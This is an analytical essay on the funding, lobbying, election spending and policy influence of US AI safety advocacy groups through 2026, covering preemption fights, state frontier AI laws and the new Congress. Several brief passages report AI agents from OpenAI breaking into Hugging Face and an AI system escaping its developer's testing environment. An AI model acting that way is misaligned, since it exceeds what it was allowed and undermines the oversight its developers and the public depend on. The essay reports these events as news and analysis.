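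Disclosure law covers lobbying more thoroughly than it covers donors. If an organisation has its own lobbyists, its quarterly reports to Congress include its lobbying costs, to the nearest $10,000, but generally don't identify who paid for the lobbying. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of her working time, so the reports may leave out a chief executive who occasionally meets a senator.

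Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which struck down limits on independent political spending. They can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election, provided they don't coordinate with a candidate. They must name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4), and the public generally has no right to know who gave to that group (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours stricter campaign finance rules, counted at least $1.9 billion of this "dark money" in the 2024 federal races.

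### Three main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its policy funding has mostly gone to research and training. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) lists $97 million for CSET at Georgetown and $15.5 million for RAND's work on AI and biological risks. Nearly $3 million went to the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had publicly listed only one grant for direct advocacy, to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

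The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed advocates more often, including the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. The Future of Life Institute campaigns itself and makes grants, including a fairly large one to Encode. A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, left the Institute with little need to raise money. Longview Philanthropy doesn't publish most of its grants, and the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors.

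### How much money reaches advocates?

In 2025, after the Center for AI Policy had closed for lack of money, former staff estimated that under 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Their best guess was:

2.5% × $800 million = $20 million a year

The figures behind this estimate are weak. Published grants suggested a share below 2%, which was adjusted upwards because funders may keep political grants private and individual gifts don't appear in the lists. A person familiar with the field suggested 2.5%. The estimate gave a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15% for the true share, and total AI safety spending was thought to be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Advocates would therefore receive $4 million a year if both numbers were at the low end and $300 million if both were at the high end. The estimate also appeared in an appeal for readers to give more to advocacy.

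Jason Green-Lowe had separately estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and a colleague thought five to one was more realistic. Neither ratio includes technical alignment researchers. Both depend on how people are classified, since a policy expert who writes a report that a colleague then hands to an aide could count as either a researcher or an advocate.

Even so, if the best guess is right, the advocates had far less money than the technology industry. The AI safety groups, including ARI, which had the largest team, shared $20 million that had to cover much more than lobbying. Meta alone reported over $24 million in federal lobbying in 2024. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so OpenAI is a closer comparison. It reported $1.76 million in 2024, nearly four times the AI Policy Network's annual rate of spending in 2025.

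Political fundraising in 2026 far exceeded the estimate. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That $20 million is as much as all direct advocacy was estimated to receive in a year. But Anthropic had given a quarter of the $80 million, and Public First spent much of its money on elections. The older estimate covered groups that brief aides and promote bills. It may still be roughly right for them, since several were looking for funds when the former staff wrote, and money spent on election advertising doesn't pay for their lobbying.

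### Two networks in the midterms

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First months later to oppose Leading the Future. Carson is also president of ARI. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

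Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page, *Public First*, have the most detailed figures. They track independent expenditures, which are funds spent for or against candidates without their involvement. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to the nonprofit, not for elections); Anthropic staff (about $3.2 million to super PACs) |
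| Independent expenditures | $37.3 million by 22 November | $23.3 million by 22 October |
| Total midterm spending, per NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by the group's own count |
| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The rows differ partly because federal tallies leave out state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship. Totals can also count transferred money twice, once when a committee passes it on and again when the recipient spends it. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, as Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* notes.

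Public First's $63 million is the least certain figure, because the group supplied it and the copy in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) predates the election. Final totals were not yet available in early December. On 2 December, the tracker showed fundraising by Public First's main super PAC only up to 30 September.

Leading the Future also raised less than it advertised. In April it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs had reported only $80.8 million by late November. Some of the difference may have gone to its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors. Some never arrived because Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

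Bores wrote New York's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, which he lost in June. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge traces the approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against candidates who wanted regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. One expensive defeat can warn every member of Congress. This one also brought in donors for the other side, since Public First Action attributed the $20 million it raised in ten days to a backlash against such spending.

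### Who is behind Public First?

Anthropic's condition bars spending its $40 million on elections, but the money can still free up other funds for them. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend it on public education. If a company then gives $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that for its education work and spend the first $10 million on an election without breaking the company's condition.

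Before the New York primary, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action, a nonprofit, had given at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic's money couldn't legally be part of this, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom the group declined to name. Transformer found this secrecy hard to reconcile with the group's top listed policy issue, accountability and transparency. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

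Many of the named donors work at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the main Public First super PAC, and five employees, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the company, gave a total of about $2.15 million. Together, these gifts made up 64% of the $4.91 million the super PAC had raised by the end of September. They are personal gifts that it can use in campaigns, and an alignment researcher may well give because he is worried about AI. But voters who see the advertisements cannot distinguish that motive from an employee's interest in his company.

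Transformer considered Leading the Future more open because its super PACs named all their donors. But by October, the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment.

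### Do a few donors shape policy?

Politico made the best-documented case against the funders in October 2023. It found that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

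Federal law allows nonprofits to pay the fellows' salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from the bias, misinformation and privacy threats that AI systems already cause.

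Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't steer them to particular offices. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot also pointed out that Congress has too few technical experts of its own, and that other bodies, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund fellows too.

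Politico found a more direct attempt at influence by a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

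This evidence shows that one donor paid for a great deal of access, but not that a fellow changed a bill. The senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions. Open Philanthropy also later declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, whose main product was a licensing bill, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Open Philanthropy was promoting licensing. Some people in the AI safety community suspected the opposite bias, that funders close to AI companies were reluctant to fund efforts to put pressure on those companies.

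A funder can have this kind of power by deciding which organisations exist, even if it never dictates their conclusions. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research. That may be true of every paper it publishes, but an institution with one main donor can't easily find out what would happen if it seriously displeased that donor. Several large funders with different views would reduce the problem more than any written guarantee.

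### Do safety rules serve Anthropic's interests?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends public rules to its own advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that California's frontier AI law, which the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements.

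The charge is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. A hypothetical $10 million audit would take 1% of a developer's budget if it spends $1 billion, but 0.1% if it spends $10 billion. An exemption protects start-ups below the threshold but not mid-sized competitors just above it. Anthropic could also gain because customers trust a company that asks for rules. The researcher Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PAC fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

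Some funders also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropy. That means he would not profit personally, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation's spokesperson said it was misguided to think that money motivated its grants, and argued that rules for frontier models burden the richest companies most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, disagreed because he thought any limit on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leading companies.

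Both arguments can be right about different rules. A licence that only a few companies could afford would protect those companies, while a duty to report accidents would fall mainly on them. MIRI's proposed halt would be disastrous for Anthropic, so regulatory capture is a poor explanation of why MIRI wants it. The charge fits Anthropic's own draft bill much better, because the company chose the terms and the bill would give the government less power over it than some advocates want.

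ARI publicly criticised Anthropic's draft bill, even though Carson helped found a network that has received $40 million from the company. A front group would be unlikely to do that, but a single disagreement doesn't settle how independent ARI is. A harder test of its independence would come if Congress were about to pass Anthropic's version and ARI had to choose between that and no bill.

### Left-leaning groups in Republican states

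The conservative Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (April 2026) looked at Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. Republicans control all three states, and the Trump administration opposed their plans to regulate AI. The newspaper noted that Encode's founder had interned for Cori Bush, a left-wing Democrat, and had described philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar as her main funders. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz gives heavily to Democrats.

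The Examiner also found signs that the groups worked together. In Nebraska, they hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March. A few days after they registered, a Republican introduced the bill they wanted. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a similar bill days later. Encode also commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, and quoted the poll in mass texts urging voters to press their representatives.

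Both groups replied that they work with Republicans and Democrats. The Secure AI Project added that politicians often approach it first, because voters want safeguards. If so, the timing of lobbying and donations is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Groups normally hire lobbyists when they know a bill is coming, and a donation can reward a politician for a position they already hold. A poll that a campaign group pays for is also weak evidence of what voters want, because the group can choose the wording.

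The links to the left are through staff and money, but the requests don't follow party lines. Republicans sponsored the bills, which would have made AI companies publish safety plans, against the wishes of a Republican president. The more important omission is the Secure AI Project's list of donors. A Nebraska legislator can judge a bill on its text, but may reasonably want to know who funded the people promoting it.

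### What working across parties looks like

An organisation can work with both parties by hiring from both, as the AI Policy Network did with its lobbyists. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the former Tea Party organiser Brendan Steinhauser, puts most of its effort into winning over conservatives. Another Tea Party veteran, Amy Kremer, leads Humans First. A pastor or Republican aide who would ignore a researcher funded by a Democratic donor may listen to Steinhauser or Kremer.

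This division of labour can make a movement bipartisan even if its individual members aren't balanced. The Alliance's lobbying arm and the AI Policy Network have both lobbied on at least one bill, the Chip Security Act. But partners recruited through different arguments may want different policies. Humans First and the Action Fund can both support tests for dangerous models, for example, but would probably take opposite sides on a bill to admit more skilled foreign workers.

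The super PACs went further and aimed different advertisements at each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement funded by an AI super PAC called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Such a network is nonpartisan in that it isn't tied to a party, but it spends money to make voters more partisan.

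By 22 October, Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Bores accounted for $13.2 million of the Democratic total, and the remaining $2.4 million was less than Public First spent supporting Republicans. Leading the Future spent $10.3 million supporting Democrats and $18.8 million supporting Republicans. It also spent $8.2 million on attacks, all against Bores.

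Supporting candidates in both parties also angers people in both. Public First spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, against a challenger from her party's left. One reader of Transformer's article complained that such spending was alienating potential allies on the left, and that the network had backed Trump supporters with no real commitment to AI safety over moderate Republicans. A group that wants 60 votes in the Senate can't avoid all such choices, but it can ask candidates for a specific commitment before paying for their advertisements.

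## Has the advocacy changed US policy?

Spending on lobbyists and advertisements is evidence of a group's effort, and meetings are evidence that somebody listened, but neither is enough to show that the group changed policy. Better evidence includes wording or a specific idea that an advocate published before it appeared in a bill, a vote that would have gone the other way without the campaign, and lawmakers' testimony about who or what persuaded them. All of this evidence can mislead. Many groups may have asked for the same clause, nobody can observe how a vote would have gone without the campaign, and lawmakers may give undeserved credit to people whose support they need.

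Political scientists have had trouble finding large effects from advocacy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. Policy did not change on most of them, and money was a weak predictor of which side won. Experiments in state legislatures have had mixed results. An email campaign in New Hampshire made legislators more likely to support an anti-smoking bill, but four later lobbying experiments in two other legislatures detected no effect. The research on endorsements that the Center for AI Policy's staff cited shows only a correlation.

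If policy usually stays as it is, defending existing law is easier than changing it. AI safety groups mostly want new laws, but in their biggest fight so far they defended state laws against Congress and the White House.

### Three attempts to override the states

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's version, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from a federal broadband programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2025), which urged senators to reject the provision. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

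This is the vote that advocacy is most likely to have changed, because the House had already passed the ban and Senate leaders had kept a version of it. But the count exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final move against it, had first tried to negotiate a shorter ban with him. She then said the measure could let technology companies exploit children, creative artists and conservatives, but didn't mention loss of control. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had campaigned against the ban, as had child safety groups, unions and state officials from both parties. The campaign as a whole may well have been decisive, but there is no good way to measure how much the AI safety groups contributed.

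The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill and failed again, as Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" ones from some of the broadband money. In March 2026 Republicans planned a third attempt in Congress by adding preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

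Advocates could therefore stop Congress from overriding the states, but not the president from trying. It is less clear how much the order achieved. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects to each federal move and argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that EPIC considers much weaker. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but this inference requires the same caution as advocates' claims of success.

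### ARI's campaign against the June draft

The next attempt at preemption, the Great American AI Act, also included safety rules. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Trahan had already announced that she was working on such a bill, and ARI started its campaign before the draft came out.

In May, ARI launched a petition in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, with groups including Encode, Public Citizen and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible. It then paid for advertisements in her district, which began the week the draft came out, according to ArcaMax. The advertisements warned about risks to children and civil rights, and asked viewers to call Trahan and sign the petition. By then the petition had over 4,000 signatures, MacKenzie reports in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

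Opposition grew quickly after the release:

- On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the draft. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort in collaboration with ARI, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).
- On 17 June, Massachusetts groups including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center asked Trahan to reconsider (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).
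- On 18 June, more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organisations asked congressional leaders to reject it (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)).

Some of the opposition came from Trahan's own party in the House. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Their opposition might worry Trahan more than the 4,000 signatures, because she needs her colleagues' votes.

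The preemption clause then changed twice.

| | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would give way | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Replaced by federal versions that states could help to enforce | The clause's stated targets | Survive where they are stricter |
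| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsor's summary | Not reported |

The June clause would also have applied to laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. The July clause would not affect such laws, but it appears to omit the three-year limit, which would be worse for the states.

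*What They're Saying*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says that the bill's sponsors used seven weeks of comments from interested groups to narrow the preemption. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped to launch the petition against Trahan, thanked the sponsors for "taking feedback seriously". Trahan had told reporters as early as 9 June that she was open to changes. The release promotes her own bill, so it is not a neutral source, but the text did change in the direction critics had asked for. The release credits no specific group, and ARI is not among the organisations it quotes.

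The November change also matches a request in the letter of 18 June, which asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026). Trahan's summary of 19 November calls for "floor preemption". But federal floors are an old idea, familiar from the minimum wage, so the change may not have come from the letter. There had also been an election, and in December Trahan wrote that the July terms "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress". She thus credits the voters at least as much as the letters.

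Other parts of the rewrite also resemble earlier requests. Trahan now wants the government to be able to order specific fixes, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Fathom had asked for a power to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan would also give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest labs, two months after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in. A statement from her staff about where each idea came from would be better evidence of influence than these resemblances.

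### Did the campaign punish a real offer?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks ARI attacked the kind of deal that AI safety groups should want. The June draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal ones, made them easier to enforce, and given CAISI a legal basis and more money. In return, the industry would have got the preemption it had long wanted. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that ARI's campaign ignored the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

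He sees two deliberate bets behind this. The first is that the safety groups can get a better deal later, because states will keep passing laws and the public will care more about AI, so any early deal should fail. The second is on the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium, which ranges from unions to right-wing populists. Most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk, so AI safety groups that depend on the alliance can block a bill much more easily than they can negotiate one.

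Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would almost certainly not have passed. He is more worried about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition on an issue such as copyright or privacy. That politician has now seen that a compromise can bring hostile advertisements from the people it was meant to please. He also thinks the movement has too few organisations with political experience, so if one network makes a bad bet, there is nobody to try the alternative.

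Besides Trahan and Obernolte, four members backed the June draft: Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. All four sponsored the July bill, so the campaign did not scare off any of the draft's known supporters. But the U.S. House of Representatives record shows that no one else had joined them by early September. That fits Leicht's suspicion that other members stayed away, though Congress was on summer break for much of that time and many bills gain no sponsors in six weeks.

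The case for waiting is that the terms improved. Leicht himself called the FRONTIER Act "a good bill" and said it was worth pursuing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. The sponsors had not given up after the advertisements, and they produced the bill in seven weeks.

The improvements came with drawbacks. The July bill lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections and funding for CAISI. The November version may also lose the support of Obernolte, who had not accepted it by the end of that month, and a bill without a leading Republican behind it is less likely to become law. ARI's decision to reject the June draft also succeeded partly by luck. In June, ARI could reasonably expect Democrats to gain seats in November, but it could not have known that an attack by OpenAI's agents would dominate the news a few weeks later.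 If the attack had not happened and Republicans had kept Congress, rejecting the draft would look much worse.

### The case for one national rule

Technology companies say they cannot comply with 50 sets of rules without slowing down. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

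The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity and how quickly businesses adopt AI, as Broadband Breakfast points out. About $561 billion of the saving, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. If preemption brought in only half as much extra revenue, the saving would fall to about $320 billion:

$561 billion ÷ 2 + $39 billion = $319.5 billion

The number is also of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act, because the July clause targets a few closely related frontier safety laws and would not affect most of the 131.

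Linda Moore, who heads the trade group TechNet, cites a finding that 69% of voters think state-by-state rules would entrench the largest companies. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These results are compatible, since a person can want a single national rule that is also strict.

In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Just Security), Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, rather than the states, must act decisively to control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations. States lack some of the necessary powers. California, for example, cannot make a treaty with China or decide which chips Nvidia may export. But this is a better argument for passing a federal law than for cancelling state laws before one exists. An opinion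 article in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over preempting state laws could block a federal law that the country needs anyway.

A federal floor would end part of the dispute but leave companies with several sets of rules. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state might, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours but only from companies twice as large as those the federal law covers. That law would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage, and a court might take years to decide whether it could remain in force.

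### California, New York and Illinois

Advocates have had their clearest successes in the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action officially sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or helps a legislator develop and pass it. Because this role is public, it is better evidence of influence than an unnamed office's acceptance of an edit.

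Encode and the Secure AI Project clearly contributed to SB 53, but the law might have passed in some form without them. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had already got a tougher bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 drew on their report and left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Wiener would probably have tried again without the two groups, and Anthropic's endorsement may also have helped the bill pass.

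New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after the legislature accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois then went further with SB 315, which Trahan describes as the first state law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier labs. Encode says it helped to pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Secure AI Project's role in passing the New York and Illinois laws is harder to establish than its sponsorship in California.

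These laws also provide the best textual evidence of influence on Congress. Trahan's office says the June draft would have "federalized" all three, and the draft closely resembles them.

| State law | What it contains | Where it reappears |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A $500 million revenue threshold and 15 days to report incidents | June draft |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours to report incidents | FRONTIER Act |
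| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | June draft, with a different schedule, and FRONTIER Act |

The definitions of catastrophic risk are even more alike. SB 53's definition includes an AI system carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The FRONTIER Act names the same four crimes, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It also uses the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Two drafters working separately would be unlikely to choose the same list.

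The link between the state law and the federal bill is therefore strong. It is less clear how much the advocates influenced the state law's wording, because Wiener's staff, the governor's office, the experts and the companies could also shape it. Even so, Encode and the Secure AI Project helped pass a law whose language members of Congress later borrowed. This is better public evidence of influence than exists for any direct lobbying campaign in Washington.

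Congress is now copying laws that states wrote, which helps explain why preemption mattered so much to these groups. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, states would have had much less reason to write those laws. More state laws may follow. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships.

### Attention after the summer of 2026

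Congress paid much more attention to AI after the attack on Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals that month, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss a select committee devoted to AI. Ted Cruz said on television that "this is scary stuff" and that he hoped to make progress on a bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing.

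On 15 September ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and criticised OpenAI for taking about a week to notice what its agents had done (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). The leaders did not act. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said in a television interview that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). He then cancelled the last day of votes, and the House left until after the election.

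Advocates probably did not cause this rise in attention. They had been giving much the same warnings for years, and the new development in July was that AI agents broke into a company. It is harder to tell whether the advocates' earlier work affected what lawmakers did once they were alarmed.

A remark by Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, suggests that the advocacy did little. He said of Coxon's warning, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". If he is right, the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings and its exhibition of university research had not reached most of Congress. He can't know what every member had heard, but his description fits a Congress in which a few offices followed AI closely and the rest had barely thought about it.

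The groundwork seems to have mattered more. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill on compulsory testing in 2025, and the June draft, which drew on three state laws, came out more than a month before the attack. Congress therefore already had detailed texts to work from. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy thought that AI safety groups had missed their chance in 2023 because they had no bill ready. This time several bills were ready, though lawmakers and their staff had written most of them and the Center had closed.

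Part of even the FRONTIER Act predates the news that seemed to inspire it. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But the official summary, whose file name is dated 21 July, already describes the emergency power to stop a model. OpenAI had discovered its agents' probable role in the attack only one day before that date. The sponsors may have added or strengthened some provisions in response, but they can hardly have designed the whole procedure in a day. The attack probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to shape its text.

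Several of the most active members also had their own reasons to care about AI. Foster is a physicist, and Obernolte has a degree in AI and led a House task force on it with Lieu in 2024. Greg Casar is a better example of persuasion. MIRI's book reportedly convinced him that AI threatens human survival, and he went on to introduce the House version of the superintelligence ban. The bill has not become law, but his case is unusually good evidence of influence because he named the argument that changed his mind and then acted on it.

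The advocates' reputation also gave opponents a way to dismiss the warnings. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and have some ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who leads a group that supports the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". If AI safety had no wealthy donors, it would have been easier to present Coxon as an employee acting alone out of conscience.

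### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they held 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three House seats undecided. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Voters in ten states also decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and, according to Trahan, chose limits in all but one case.

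These results show that voters care about AI, but not that they wanted the safety groups' proposals. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill from a new data centre would count in the exit poll alongside someone who fears extinction. A House candidate described hearing both sorts of concern in The New Republic article *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. Voters asked about scams, children's safety and jobs, and a 73-year-old watermelon grower asked about "rogue bots" that "might just kill us all". At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, or more than half including those about data centres.

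A new House caucus on AI safety began on 19 November with 29 members, eight of them Republicans. A caucus is an informal group with no power to approve bills. This one will arrange briefings after serious incidents, endorse bipartisan bills and put congressional offices in touch with outside experts, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026). It could do some of the work that the Center for AI Policy once did from outside Congress.

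The members include Casar; Foster, who toured the Center's exhibition; and Valerie Foushee, whom Public First spent $1.6 million to help. Each had contact with the movement, its ideas or its money before joining. This is weak evidence that the contact led them to join, because groups look for members who already agree with them. The announcement cites the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the reason Congress needs to act.

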